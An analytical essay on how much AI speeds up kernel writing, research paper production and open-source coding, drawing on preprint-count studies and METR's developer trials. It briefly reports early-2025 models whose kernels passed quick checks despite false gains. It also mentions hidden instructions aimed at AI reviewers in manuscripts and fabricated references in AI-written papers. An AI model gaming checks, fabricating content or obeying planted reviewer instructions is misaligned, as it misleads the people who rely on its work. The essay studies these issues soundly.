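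The task-property explanation predicts a large speedup for kernel work, which takes people a long time, can be checked quickly and automatically, and has a short feedback loop. There is good evidence that AI can now write fast kernels. But there is little evidence on how much AI speeds up the work, because nearly all of these studies timed the kernels and hardly any timed the people. The clear problem was quality. In early 2025, models scored well on a quick check, but a large part of the apparent gain was false.

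A defender of the explanation could reply that verifiability includes reliability, so a task with an unreliable check was never easy to verify. That definition is fair, but it makes the explanation harder to apply. In February 2025, kernel writing looked like a model case of easy verification to people who knew the field well, and only outside inspection showed that their checks were unsound. Predicting where AI will save time therefore requires asking both whether a task has a check and whether anyone has tried hard to pass it with a wrong answer.

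## Paper writing: hard to check, yet output rises

Research papers have no equivalent of a kernel checker, which returns a result within seconds, though the result is sometimes wrong. A reader has to judge whether the question matters, whether the experiments support the claims, whether rival methods got a fair test, and whether someone has already done the same work.

Peer review is the closest thing ML has to an official check. A conference sends each submission to several researchers, who recommend accepting or rejecting it, and an area chair weighs their reviews. Authors wait months for a decision. Reviewers often disagree, and they have a lot to read. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) reports that the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) received 24,661 submissions from 76,159 authors in 2026 and accepted 26.6% of them. If three people spent four hours each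 on every submission, reviewing for that one conference would take almost 300,000 hours.

Acceptance shows only that a paper convinced a handful of people, and it may take years to find out whether the result holds up. Citations, the usual proxy for quality, also accumulate slowly. *GenAI-Assisted Writing and Academic Performance* (Filimonovic, Rutzer and Wunsch, 2026) treats them as uninformative for papers published since 2023.

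So paper writing fails most of Wei's conditions for easy verification, and its feedback loop is very long. If the task-property explanation is right, AI should speed up paper writing very little. Yet researchers who write with AI appear to produce more papers.

### Counting papers before and after AI

The best-known estimate comes from Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*. They collected 2.1 million preprints, which are papers posted online without waiting for peer review, from January 2018 to June 2024. The preprints come from arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences, law and humanities).

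To identify AI use, Kusumegi and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023 and compared word frequencies in the originals and the rewrites. A statistical model used these frequencies to estimate how much of a newer abstract an LLM wrote, and they flagged any abstract above a threshold as AI-assisted. An author becomes an "adopter" in the month of their first flagged paper. The researchers then compared adopters' monthly output before and after that month with the output of similar authors who had no flagged papers, allowing for each author's usual rate.

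After adopting AI, authors posted 36.2% more preprints on arXiv, 52.9% more on bioRxiv and 59.8% more on SSRN. The gains were larger for people who probably find it harder to write in English. On arXiv, output rose 43.0% for authors with Asian names at Asian institutions and 23.7% for authors with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries. Names are a crude guide to first language, but the pattern fits the time-based explanation, since people who take longer to write without AI have more time to save.

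The study leaves out the core AI subfields so that the boom in AI research doesn't inflate the result. It therefore covers few machine learning papers.

### The problem with dating adoption

*Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models* (Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet, 2026) showed that this method can indicate a productivity gain where none exists.

Imagine an author who posts one paper a month on average, with the exact number varying at random. A useless detector flags 30% of all papers, whoever wrote them. "Adoption" is the month of the first flag, so the month before it must contain no flagged paper, and months with few papers are more likely to meet that condition. Under the usual model of random counts (a Poisson distribution), the month before adoption averages only 0.7 papers. Later months average 1 paper, as they always did. Output seems to jump by 43%, although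 the author hasn't changed anything. In general, if the detector flags a share p of papers, the false gain on a logarithmic scale is

−log(1 − p)

which depends only on p.

They then rebuilt the original analysis from arXiv data and got an average gain of 0.36 on that scale, or about 43%. Replacing the AI detector with a search for the common words "data", "paper" or "find" gave a gain of 0.37, and flagging papers at random gave 0.30. Running the real detector on a period before ChatGPT existed gave 0.11. Because the method produces similar gains without detecting AI use, its result isn't strong evidence that AI raised productivity.

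Renault and colleagues don't claim that the true effect is zero. The original team replied in August 2026 with *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2026). They accept that the artifact is real but argue that it is too small to explain the whole effect. When they made random flags as common as the detector's real ones, the detector's gain was still about 13% higher at the looser threshold and 20% higher at the stricter one.

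They also compared the output of people flagged in 2023 between the first half of 2022 and the first half of 2024, two periods that the flags could not affect. Output rose by 17.3% or 25.1%, depending on the threshold, while the same comparison on earlier data showed roughly no change. Their most cautious design puts future adopters in the control group and gave an increase of about 7%, which they treat as a lower bound.

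The before-and-after figures have no control group. Contaldi (2026), who counted arXiv submissions without using an AI detector, estimates that the number of papers outside computer science grew by 8.1% a year from 2022 to late 2025. Two years at that rate gives 17%, about the same as the lower figure. Some of that growth came from new authors, so the match may be a coincidence, but the 7% looks more reliable.

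Neither side can rule out that adopters already differed from non-adopters. An ambitious researcher with several unfinished projects has more reason to try a writing tool than someone with none, and would probably have published more anyway. Kusumegi and colleagues say they aren't making a causal claim.

A detector trained to recognise GPT-3.5's writing becomes less reliable as models and writers change. According to *Beyond Via* (2026), some researchers may have started to avoid "delve" and similar words by early 2024, while "via", which some newer models favour, has become more common in titles. Detectors will probably miss an AI draft that someone has edited heavily.

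### Published papers, and a surge in 2026

Preprints are easy to post, so a rise in their number could mean that authors lowered their standards. Filimonovic and colleagues looked at peer-reviewed journal articles instead, following 107,418 researchers in economics, psychology and other social sciences from 2019 to 2025. They classed researchers as AI-assisted writers if words typical of AI became more common in their titles and abstracts after ChatGPT's release. They then matched these researchers with similar ones whose writing showed no such change.

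AI-assisted writers published about 19% more articles than their matches in 2023, 42% more in 2024 and 72% more in 2025. Other ways of defining the groups gave between 52% and 88% for 2025. The average standing of the journals rose by only about 1%. Each author's best placement in a given year improved by 5% and their worst fell by 3%, though the fall mostly disappears after accounting for the number of papers.

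This is better evidence than preprint counts because editors and reviewers had to accept the extra articles. But the study also identified AI users from their publications. Using the share of marker words should reduce the dating problem but may not remove it. Matching also doesn't account for how ambitious researchers were or how many unfinished drafts they had.

Contaldi's counts don't rely on detectors. They show that submissions outside computer science grew at about the historical rate between 2022 and 2025. This probably doesn't contradict the findings above. If a fifth of authors each wrote 7% more papers, the total would rise by only 1.4%, which would be hard to see because monthly counts typically scatter by about 5% around their trend.

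Submissions without a computer science listing then jumped, a few months after the release of models that can work for long periods on their own. Between December 2025 and September 2026, they ran 17% above trend. Mathematics submissions ran 27% above trend, and in September 2026 they were more than double the number a year earlier. In the first nine months of 2026, single-author papers in mathematics rose by 70%, while multi-author papers rose by 33%.

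Contaldi attributes the break to these newer tools because of its timing and its pattern across fields. He can't tell which papers involved AI, but the rise is far too large and sudden to be ordinary growth, and he knows of no other event that would explain it.

### More papers or faster papers?

These increases in output would equal speedups only if people worked the same hours and wrote the same sort of paper. In that case, 7% more papers would mean a speedup of 1.07, and 72% more would mean 1.72. But researchers may also work longer, finish shelved projects or split one result into several papers. Filimonovic and colleagues also found that AI-assisted writers had more distinct co-authors. Because a paper counts once for each author, a group whose members join each other's projects can raise everybody's total without anyone working faster.

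Contaldi gives one of the few direct time measurements, from his own paper. An AI agent collected the data, ran the analysis and wrote the first draft in about 3.75 hours, while he sent it about 60 messages. He thinks the work would otherwise have taken at least a week. If a week is 40 hours, the speedup is about 11. But the 3.75 hours only cover the work up to a complete draft on 22 October, and the paper is dated 27 October. The time he spent reviewing the draft in between is the most important number for this topic, and he doesn't report it.

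The best controlled experiment also does not report how long the work took. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (Hazra, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) is a randomized controlled trial in which 297 people with a background in computer science, most of them students, each edited three abstracts. Some edited the published abstracts of 45 computer science papers from 2024, and others edited new abstracts that GPT-4o had written for the same papers from extracts. The researchers told half of each group where the text came from.

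To make people try, the researchers picked one of the three edited abstracts at random and paid a $15 bonus if reviewers accepted it. Three reviewers, mostly graduate students, compared each edited version with the published one and decided by majority vote.

| Starting text | Editors knew the source? | Average edit (characters) | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published abstract | No | 310 | 73.0% |
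| Published abstract | Yes | 248 | 73.6% |
| GPT-4o abstract | No | 245 | 70.6% |
| GPT-4o abstract | Yes | 211 | 77.3% |

The differences in acceptance are small enough to be chance, so people who started from an AI draft reached about the same standard as people who started from a published abstract. When neither group knew the source of its text, those who started from an AI draft changed less of it.

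The trial doesn't show how much time AI saves, because nobody wrote an abstract from scratch. The average session lasted 68 minutes, including the questionnaires, and Hazra and colleagues don't break this down by group. The acceptance rates also look inflated. Reviewers accepted an abstract only if they rated it above the midpoint of a scale, where the midpoint meant "as good as the original". They therefore judged that people who hadn't written the paper, and had seen only extracts, improved on the published abstract about three times in four. Those people may have improved most of the abstracts, but I'd guess the reviewers were lenient.

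### Evidence from ML itself

These effects are hardest to see in ML, because a boom in AI research and a boom in AI-assisted writing would look the same in paper counts. *Research Novelty in Information Systems Journals After ChatGPT* (2026) cites a study by Kwon and Yang of more than 218,000 computer science papers, which found that output rose after ChatGPT's release. But ML was growing very fast anyway. Submissions listed under artificial intelligence on arXiv grew by about 47% a year from 2022 to late 2025, and Contaldi finds no extra jump in 2026.

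The size of the boom is uncertain. The Insider, reporting on arXiv's figures, says that the artificial intelligence category grew more than sixfold in two years, while Contaldi's rate implies that it roughly doubled. His count includes papers cross-listed from other categories, which may explain part of the gap.

*Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) examines papers and reviews from the 2024 and 2025 editions of the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), another leading ML conference. Papers that a classifier marked as AI-aided received lower ratings overall. The gap came largely from rejected papers, and accepted papers showed no significant difference. The result for accepted papers is weak evidence that AI use doesn't affect quality, because conferences accept papers largely on their ratings, so accepted papers will have similar ratings whether or not their authors used AI.

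Outside ML, Feng, Lin and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation* that AI-assisted papers in health informatics gathered no fewer early citations than others. They warn that citations measure visibility, not scientific quality. On the available evidence, AI-assisted papers aren't uniformly worse, but nobody has shown that the extra papers are as good as the rest.

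### Wording a result and establishing it

"Writing a paper" covers both putting existing results into clear English and the separate job of finding out whether the claims are true, which involves designing and running experiments, fixing the code and ruling out other explanations.

An author can check a paper's wording almost at a glance, without any outside test, because she knows what she meant to say. If she knows that the accuracy was 81.3% and that the method failed on the smallest dataset, she will notice a sentence that gets either wrong. Establishing that the claims are true is harder. If an agent reports that a new training method beats the old one, she has to read its code, rerun the main comparison and make sure that the old method's settings were properly tuned.

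*AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research tools, also treats writing as a separate stage, because organising evidence into an argument takes different abilities from producing it. The survey reports that one fully automated system can produce a complete paper for about $15, and that another produced 100 papers in 228 hours. But such systems still don't consistently meet the standard of major conferences.

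The time account from the first section shows how much this matters. As an invented example, suppose a paper takes 200 hours by hand, 60 for wording and 140 for establishing the claims.

For the wording, the author spends 6 hours on instructions and notes, 1 hour waiting and 8 hours checking. The draft is unusable 10% of the time, which adds 0.1 × 60 = 6 hours on average. The total is 21 hours, a speedup of 2.9.

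For the claims, instructions take 15 hours, waiting takes 5 and checking takes 60. The work fails 40% of the time, which adds 0.4 × 140 = 56 hours on average. The total is 136 hours, compared with 140 without AI, a speedup of 1.03.

If she skips the 60 hours of checking and trusts the agent, her time on the claims falls to 20 hours, but 40% of her papers now contain a false result. If each false result takes up 40 hours for each of four other researchers before someone notices, each of her papers wastes an average of 0.4 × 160 = 64 hours of other researchers' time.

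| How the author uses AI | Author's hours | Other people's hours | Speedup for the author | Speedup counting everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording only | 161 | 0 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Wording and claims, checking both | 157 | 0 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Wording and claims, checking only the wording | 41 | 64 | 4.9 | 1.9 |

The last figure still overstates the benefit of AI, because it includes false papers among the finished ones. Counting papers per author shows only the 4.9.

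The split also limits how much help with wording can raise output. If wording takes 60 of 200 hours, eliminating that time raises output by at most 43%. The estimates of 7% to 36% for arXiv preprints are below that limit. The 72% for social scientists in 2025 is above it, and help with wording could explain that gain only if wording takes at least 42% of their time. It may in fields that rely heavily on prose. But Filimonovic and colleagues also found slightly larger gains by 2025 in coding-intensive subfields than in writing-intensive ones. Although they call that comparison exploratory, it suggests that by then AI was also saving time on the analysis.

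### Who does the checking

Reviewers are in a much worse position than authors to judge a paper. They didn't run the experiments, they usually have a few hours, and many can't rerun anything. So they rely partly on signs of quality that are easy to see, and good prose used to be one of them. Describing a complicated result precisely took effort and understanding, so clear, sophisticated writing suggested that the rest of the work was careful too.

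Kusumegi and colleagues found that complex writing is no longer a reliable sign of a paper's quality. They measured complexity by sentence length and syllables per word. As a rough measure of quality, they used whether a preprint posted since 2023 had appeared in a peer-reviewed venue by June 2024. More complex writing went with a better chance of publication among papers without signs of AI, but with a worse chance among AI-assisted papers. They found the same reversal in the scores from 28,000 reviews of 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024, so it holds in ML too.

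They conclude that complex AI prose often hides weak research. The most complex abstracts may instead have come from people who pasted in the model's text without revising it and were also careless about the rest of their work. Either way, reviewers can no longer use polished writing to tell careful papers from careless ones. That check was quick but never very reliable, and AI has made it less so.

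Checking can also depend on experience. In the abstract-editing trial, editors with doctorates made more changes to AI-written text than to human-written text, while less experienced editors did the opposite. Hazra and colleagues suggest that inexperienced writers mistake fluency for quality. But reviewers accepted both kinds of abstract at similar rates, so the trial doesn't show that the extra changes were needed.

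Some authors now skip even easy checks, such as confirming that a reference exists, which takes about a minute. The Next Web reports a study in which roughly one paper in 2,828 contained at least one fabricated reference in 2023, one in 458 in 2025, and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. That is still well under 1% of papers, but it shows that a quick check does no good when the person who could do it has little reason to.

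arXiv has tried to push the work back to authors. Under a rule it clarified in May 2026, authors who submit a paper with clear evidence of unchecked AI output face a one-year ban. 404 Media quotes arXiv's examples, which include invented references and a leftover note from the model asking the author to fill in the real numbers. The reasoning is that if the authors didn't check those, readers "can't trust anything in the paper". The threshold is "incontrovertible evidence", according to CERN Courier (2026), so the rule catches people who left traces and misses those who tidied up.

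Survey articles, which summarise other people's research, are hard to check but appear to be written by AI more often than other papers. *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (2026) estimates that AI wrote 21.4% of computer science surveys on arXiv between 2023 and 2025, compared with 14.0% of other papers. A second detector gave 20.0% and 11.4%. A survey needs no experiments and is mostly text, but its author can only check a draft properly by reading the papers it describes. The Decoder reports that arXiv called many survey submissions little more than an "annotated bibliography". arXiv's computer science section now requires proof of peer review before accepting a survey.

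Monthly submissions to arXiv have still about doubled in two years, reaching 40,363 in September 2026 and generating almost 9,000 support tickets (Boboris, 2026, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*). Boboris explains that before AI there was a practical limit to how many papers one person could produce, and moderators could stop people who went well beyond it. Since 1 October, arXiv has limited each submitter to two papers a month.

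The limit may not help much. In mathematics, Contaldi attributes two-thirds of the growth (on a logarithmic scale) to a larger number of authors and only 18% to more papers per author. Submissions did not visibly drop in the first three weeks of October. But according to The Insider, Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, says a fairly small share of authors takes up a disproportionate amount of moderators' time. This is compatible with Contaldi's estimate, since a few bad submissions may take longer to deal with than many ordinary ones.

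Conferences could try to automate reviewing, which would give paper writing the fast, inexpensive score it lacks. Contaldi cites an estimate that 21% of the reviews at a major ML conference in late 2025 were entirely AI-generated. But if authors can query an automated reviewer, they can optimise for its score. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 230 publications and records on AI in research and reviewing, describes hidden instructions to AI reviewers in public manuscripts, and experiments in which authors' changes raised a reviewer's score without improving the evidence. Kernel optimisation has the same problem, but kernels can be tested by fuzzing, which doesn't work on papers.

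Wang and colleagues conclude that trustworthy evaluation is now "the binding constraint". Generating and revising text is easy to scale, but judging whether a claim is sound and new still takes a qualified person's time. Software firms have a similar problem when AI-written code piles up waiting for review.

### Does this refute the explanation?

Most of the anomaly in a 36% or 72% rise in output goes away if we treat wording a paper and checking its claims as separate jobs, rather than as one hard-to-check task. Authors save time on wording, which they can check quickly, as the use claim predicts. Some also save time by leaving the claims unchecked, so their apparent speedup comes partly from other people doing that checking.

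This does require a change to the explanation. Verifiability can't be a fixed property of a task, because a paragraph that its author can check in a minute takes a reviewer days. This was easy to overlook with kernels, since an automatic test takes the same time whoever runs it. For papers, a prediction has to specify who checks, what they already know and whether they suffer the consequences of a mistake.

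The first section's rule was to judge how checkable a task is before seeing the speedup. This repair also requires choosing the part and the checker in advance, because almost any task has some part that somebody can check easily. None of the studies here did this, and they weren't designed to test this explanation. The split between wording and claims is a reasonable reading of their results, but they didn't measure it.

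The training claim fits this evidence less well. No program can reliably score an abstract, yet GPT-4o's abstracts, after light editing, did as well as published ones. Karpathy's account allows for this, because models can learn by imitating the enormous amount of existing prose. But then a model can become good at a task without easy scoring, at least where there are plenty of examples to copy.

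Mathematics also fits poorly with the feedback-loop half of the explanation. Between September 2025 and September 2026, submissions nearly tripled in differential geometry and grew by a factor of about 2.4 in number theory. They grew by a factor of only 1.6 in numerical analysis and in optimisation, where researchers can often run code to see whether a method works. If fast automatic feedback mattered most, one might have expected submissions to grow more in these last two fields.

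Paper counts may be misleading here. A reader should be able to check a proof from the page alone, even if it takes weeks. Contaldi thinks the newer tools can now take some research problems through to a solution. If so, AI is helping to establish claims as well as to word them. But many of the new proofs may instead be wrong, and their authors may have left readers to find the errors. Submission counts can't distinguish between these possibilities, so nobody will know how much of the doubling is correct mathematics until mathematicians have checked a good sample of the new papers.

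## Experienced developers on familiar code: good feedback, yet slower

Most code is easier to check than a research paper, because a programmer can run it and see within minutes whether it works. Large open-source projects also tend to have test suites that contributors have built up over years. Someone fixing a bug in such a project can reproduce it, change the code, and rerun the tests to learn quickly whether the bug is gone and whether anything else has broken.

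In a randomized controlled trial in early 2025, METR found that experienced developers working on projects they knew well took longer with AI than without it. Both versions of the task-property explanation predict a speedup in this case. A program can score code that comes with tests, so models should have had plenty of good practice at writing it. And a person who knows the project well should need much less time to judge a change than to write one.

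### The trial of early 2025

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a METR study of 16 developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects. On average, they had worked on their project for five years and made 1,500 commits (saved sets of changes) to it.

Each developer listed real work that the project needed, such as bug fixes and new features, and split anything longer than about two hours into parts. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. After the forecasts, the researchers randomly allowed AI on 136 tasks and prohibited it on 110. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool they liked, or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models at the time.

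The developers earned $150 an hour, recorded their screens and reported how long each task took. They finished each task by submitting a pull request, a proposed change to the project, which another developer usually reviewed. The reported time included any fixes the reviewer requested, but not the reviewer's own time.

Earlier field studies mostly counted pull requests or lines of code. Those counts can rise because AI writes longer code or because people split their work into smaller pieces. Fixing the list of tasks before the random assignment avoids that problem.

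Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI. The 95% confidence interval, the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well, runs from 2% to 39% longer. As a speedup, the central estimate is 0.84. Hardly anyone had expected that:

| Estimate | Change in time with AI | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| 34 economics experts, forecast | −39% | 1.64 |
| 54 machine learning experts, forecast | −38% | 1.61 |
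| The developers, before the work | −24% | 1.32 |
| The developers, after the work | −20% | 1.25 |
| Measured | +19% | 0.84 |

The developers' forecasts correlated fairly well with how long tasks actually took, and AI didn't slow them down on the tasks where they expected it to help most (a time saving of a third or more). So they could roughly tell which tasks suited AI, but they greatly overestimated how much it would help.

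### How solid the 19% is

The estimate comes from a regression, a formula fitted to all 246 tasks:

log(time taken) = α + β × AI + δ × log(forecast time without AI) + error

The variable AI is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 otherwise. The forecast is a proxy for the task's difficulty, so β measures the effect of AI on time for tasks that were forecast to be equally hard. The percentage change in time is e^β − 1, so a β of about 0.17 gives a 19% increase.

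The adjustment matters because harder tasks happened to land in the AI group slightly more often. Developers had expected the AI tasks to take 116 minutes on average without AI, and the others 106. Without adjustment, the AI tasks took 34% longer. Adjusting only for the difference in forecasts reduces that to about 22%.

Becker and colleagues tested whether other factors could explain the slowdown. On tasks with usable recordings, the slowdown was 25% by recording length and 24% by the developers' own reports. Among developers who finished everything on their list, it was 21%. Some developers used a different editor when they couldn't use AI, but those with comparable editors in both conditions still had a slowdown of 24%. Developers used AI on a task where it was forbidden in only 3 of 54 recordings, and they mostly used up-to-date models. Four other ways of calculating the effect also gave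 a slowdown.

Still, the study had only 16 developers, and AI slowed 12 of them and sped up four. The interval's lower end is a 2% slowdown, which is close to no effect, and the interval widens somewhat when the calculation accounts for which developers METR happened to recruit. A large speedup like the one the experts forecast is very unlikely for this group, but the slowdown could be small or serious.

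### How much of it was machine learning

Four of the eleven projects named in the study are ML libraries. scikit-learn is a general-purpose collection of ML methods, flair and transformers provide language models and tools for working with text, and GPT-NeoX is a program for training large language models. They supplied 40 of the 246 tasks, about 16%, from four developers. Another 55 tasks came from projects whose names Becker and colleagues withheld, so the ML share may be higher. Most of the rest was ordinary software, including a Haskell compiler and jsdom, which imitates a web browser in JavaScript.

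Forty tasks are too few for a separate estimate, and they cover only the maintenance of ML software. Nobody in the trial had to decide which experiment to run or interpret a training curve.

One of the four, Quentin Anthony, who worked on GPT-NeoX, was an exception to the average. He took 38% less time with AI, according to The Decoder (2025). That is a speedup of 1.6, but it is based on ten tasks, five with AI and five without. In Engineering Enablement's podcast interview *Unpacking METR's findings*, Anthony says AI could often finish documentation, unit tests and refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does) from a single request.

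The models did badly for him on GPU kernels, producing bloated code or needing too much back-and-forth, which he attributes to a lack of kernel code in the training data. Kernels are easy to test, unlike documentation, so the amount of training data explains his experience in early 2025 better than ease of checking does.

### Familiarity shortens the time AI has to beat

The time account from the first section shows how someone can lose time on work that is easy to check. Suppose a project's maintainer can fix a bug by hand in 40 minutes. Describing the problem to the AI, waiting for it and checking the result take 30 minutes in total, and the result is good in half of cases. In the other half, the maintainer still has to fix the bug by hand, so using the AI takes 50 minutes on average.

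30 + 0.5 × 40 = 50 minutes

This is a speedup of 0.8. A newcomer to the same project might need two hours for the fix, mostly to find the relevant code. With the same overhead and success rate, the newcomer takes 30 + 0.5 × 120 = 90 minutes, a speedup of 1.3. The model and the test suite are the same in both cases.

| Developer | Time by hand | Overhead | Success rate | Time with AI | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
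| Maintainer | 40 min | 30 min | 50% | 50 min | 0.8 |
| Maintainer | 40 min | 30 min | 75% | 40 min | 1.0 |
| Maintainer | 40 min | 25 min | 80% | 33 min | 1.2 |
| Newcomer | 120 min | 30 min | 50% | 90 min | 1.3 |
| Newcomer who checks slowly | 120 min | 60 min | 50% | 120 min | 1.0 |

The maintainer gains only if the AI succeeds more than 30/40 = 75% of the time, while the newcomer's threshold is 25%. The last row shows that familiarity can also lower the threshold, because someone who doesn't know the code takes longer to judge a change to it. Finding out which effect is larger requires measurement.

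For the second half of the tasks in the trial, developers rated how much experience they had with that type of work and whether they would need to look anything up. The slowdown was larger on tasks they knew well and on tasks they could do without looking anything up. Becker and colleagues call this evidence moderate, since the study wasn't large enough to compare subgroups reliably.

The developers' comments are consistent with this. One who had never used Git hooks (scripts that run automatically when someone saves a change) thought the task would have taken three more hours without AI. Another learned from Cursor that his project already had a helper function he needed. But a third said, about a part of the code he maintained, that there was "no way agent mode can do better than me".

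These tasks were also small by design. Developers described them as normal work "sampled from the small end". Any fixed overhead of using AI takes up a larger share of a short task, although a short, well-defined task may also be easier for the AI.

### What the tests did not check

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five. One is the developers' familiarity with the code, and three others concern how well the AI could do the work.

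The first possible explanation for the slowdown is the size and age of the projects, which averaged about ten years old and 1.1 million lines of code. Developers complained that the AI made odd changes in unrelated parts of the code and struggled to edit very long files. However, one project, stdlib, raises the average size with its 8 million lines, and about half of the 14 projects have roughly 300,000 or fewer. The study doesn't report whether the slowdown was larger in the bigger projects, so the evidence is limited to the developers' comments and a comparison with earlier experiments, in which AI helped people write small programs from scratch.

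Another factor is that maintainers know things about a project that nobody has written down, such as which odd-looking line protects users of an old version. One developer compared the AI to a new contributor who doesn't know where a change belongs. He could have explained all of this in the request, but specifying the task would then have taken longer.

The last of the three is unreliable output. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the changes that Cursor generated. Three-quarters said they read every line of AI code they used, all said they had to modify it, and 56% said they often made major changes. One spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before he discarded it all and wrote the code himself.

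The recordings only partly support the explanation, implied by the use claim, that checking took up the time. Developers spent about 9% of their time on AI-allowed tasks reviewing and cleaning up AI output, and another 4% waiting for it. If a task takes 100 minutes without AI and 119 with it, reviewing, cleaning up and waiting take about 15 of the 119 minutes. Removing all of that time would still leave about 104 minutes, so there would still be no speedup. The calculation is crude, because the labelled recordings lean towards shorter tasks, and some of the time developers spent testing code was really spent checking the AI's work. But reviewing and waiting alone can't explain why AI didn't help. Developers also had to write requests, and much of the work they requested was of no use.

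Part of the reason is that changes to these projects had to do more than pass the tests. They also had to meet high standards for code style, documentation and new tests for the new behaviour. In preliminary work that Becker and colleagues mention, agents running Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often write the core of a change correctly in several of the same projects. But they fell short of the full requirements, typically because they left out documentation or important tests, or broke the style rules.

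The maintainer of jsdom, who took part in the trial, has described this in detail. Work on jsdom is unusually easy to check because the project follows published web standards and has a large shared suite of tests for them. He found Cursor's agent surprisingly bad at matching the project's style. When he asked for many similar tests, it ignored the conventions in neighbouring files, invented situations instead of reproducing the reported bug, and added needless comments. With a carefully refined request, it would write three or four good tests in a row and then go wrong again.

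The models were also poor at turning web standards into code, even though the standards are written almost like programs. He thinks they relied on outdated versions from their training data. In a long exchange, Google's Gemini kept generating arguments for a constant that doesn't exist in the standard. Writing tests with AI took him 4 hours and 20 minutes instead of the hour he had expected. He admits it might have taken even longer without AI, and he also misjudged tasks he did without it, so he trusts the average over his own impressions. He felt AI made the repetitive work more engaging, but not faster.

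In March 2025, at least for this maintainer, implementing a web standard against a shared test suite was not one of the models' strengths. This does not fit the claim that models get good wherever a program can score the work.

### Why developers kept using it

Developers could choose whether to use AI on the tasks that allowed it. Anyone who noticed that it was wasting time could have stopped, so in principle they should have lost no more than a few minutes to failed attempts. Becker and colleagues therefore list over-optimism as the fifth likely cause of the slowdown. The developers thought AI saved time, so they kept using it where it didn't.

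The usual explanation covers feedback on the code but leaves out feedback on whether AI saves time. A developer learns within minutes whether the code works, but never learns how long the same task would have taken without AI. After months of work on the study, the developers still mistakenly believed AI had made them 20% faster, despite good feedback on their code.

Anthony thinks he gained time because he had already noticed this problem in his own work and learned to stop early. He describes people who spend 30 minutes trying to get a kernel out of a model, then another 30 because they can't accept that the first 30 were wasted. He tries for about ten minutes before writing the function himself. He has no controlled evidence that this rule works, but it reduces the time lost to a failed attempt.

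The developers may have accepted part of the slowdown in exchange for easier work. Some said that working with AI took less effort, and 69% continued to use Cursor after the study. But others noticed no difference in effort, and the developers' estimates show that few of them knew they were working more slowly.

Becker and colleagues found mixed, unclear or no evidence for nine more possible causes:

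| Possible cause | What they found |
|---|---|
| Developers overused AI because they were in an experiment | Some said so, but there was no clear difference from those who reported normal use |
| The tasks were unusual | They were standard work, but shorter than average |
| AI led developers to do more than the task required | They wrote 47% more code per forecast hour, which could be chance, and those who reported doing more had a smaller slowdown |
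| Developers left AI tasks for when they were tired | They chose their own order, but nobody reported this |
| Heavy AI users declined to join | Possible, though nobody mentioned it during recruitment |
| AI led to worse first submissions | Repairs after review took 15 minutes with AI and 9 without, which could be chance |
| Developers were unskilled with the tools | No clear improvement during the first 50 hours with Cursor |
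| The AI was slow to respond | Developers disagreed about whether it mattered |
| Cursor used too little computing power per request | Nobody tried the more expensive methods |

Many critics of the study focused on the developers' skill with AI tools. The one developer with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience seemed to be roughly 25% faster with AI. But after publication, a second developer, whom AI had slowed down, reported that he'd had over 100 hours. Including his tasks brings the estimated speedup for developers with more than 50 hours to about zero. Two developers are too few to settle whether skill explains the slowdown.

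### The second trial

METR started a new experiment in August 2025. By then, many developers used agents that could work on their own for longer, such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. METR (2026) reported the results in February. The data cover 57 developers, 143 projects and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had been in the first trial.

| Group | Change in time with AI | 95% interval | Speedup |
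|---|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84 |
| Returning developers, late 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22 |
| New developers, late 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04 |

Neither of the newer estimates rules out zero effect. The change for the returning developers is still large, but a modest improvement in the tools is enough to produce it. In the invented example above, if the overhead falls from 30 to 25 minutes and the success rate rises from 50% to 80%, while the maintainer's knowledge of the code and the project's tests stay the same, the maintainer's time drops from 50 minutes to 33, about 18% less than by hand.

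The difference between the two newer groups fits poorly with the idea that familiarity and project size caused most of the slowdown. METR recruited the new developers from a wider range of projects, including smaller, newer and less mature ones. If large, old projects were the main obstacle, the new group should have gained more than the returning one, but its estimated gain is smaller. The intervals overlap so much that this may be noise, and the returning developers may simply like AI tools or have become better at using them.

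METR itself considers the data an unreliable signal, mainly because some developers and tasks are missing from it. More developers than before refused to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. The pay had also dropped from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off others. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them by hand. One said he avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but would take him 20 hours by hand.

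An invented example shows how much leaving tasks out of an experiment can lower the measured speedup. A developer has ten tasks that each take two hours by hand. With AI, six of them take 1.9 hours each and the other four take half an hour each, so the total falls from 20 hours to 13.4, a speedup of 1.5. If the developer holds back the four tasks that AI speeds up most, the remaining six take 12 hours by hand and 11.4 with AI, and the measured speedup is 1.05.

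Another problem was that some developers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. The quality of the finished work sometimes differed between tasks done with and without AI. Developers who ran an agent on one task while they worked on another found it hard to say how long either had taken. Some developers had also begun to choose different kinds of tasks because of AI (task substitution), and the time saved on those tasks may not reflect their value.

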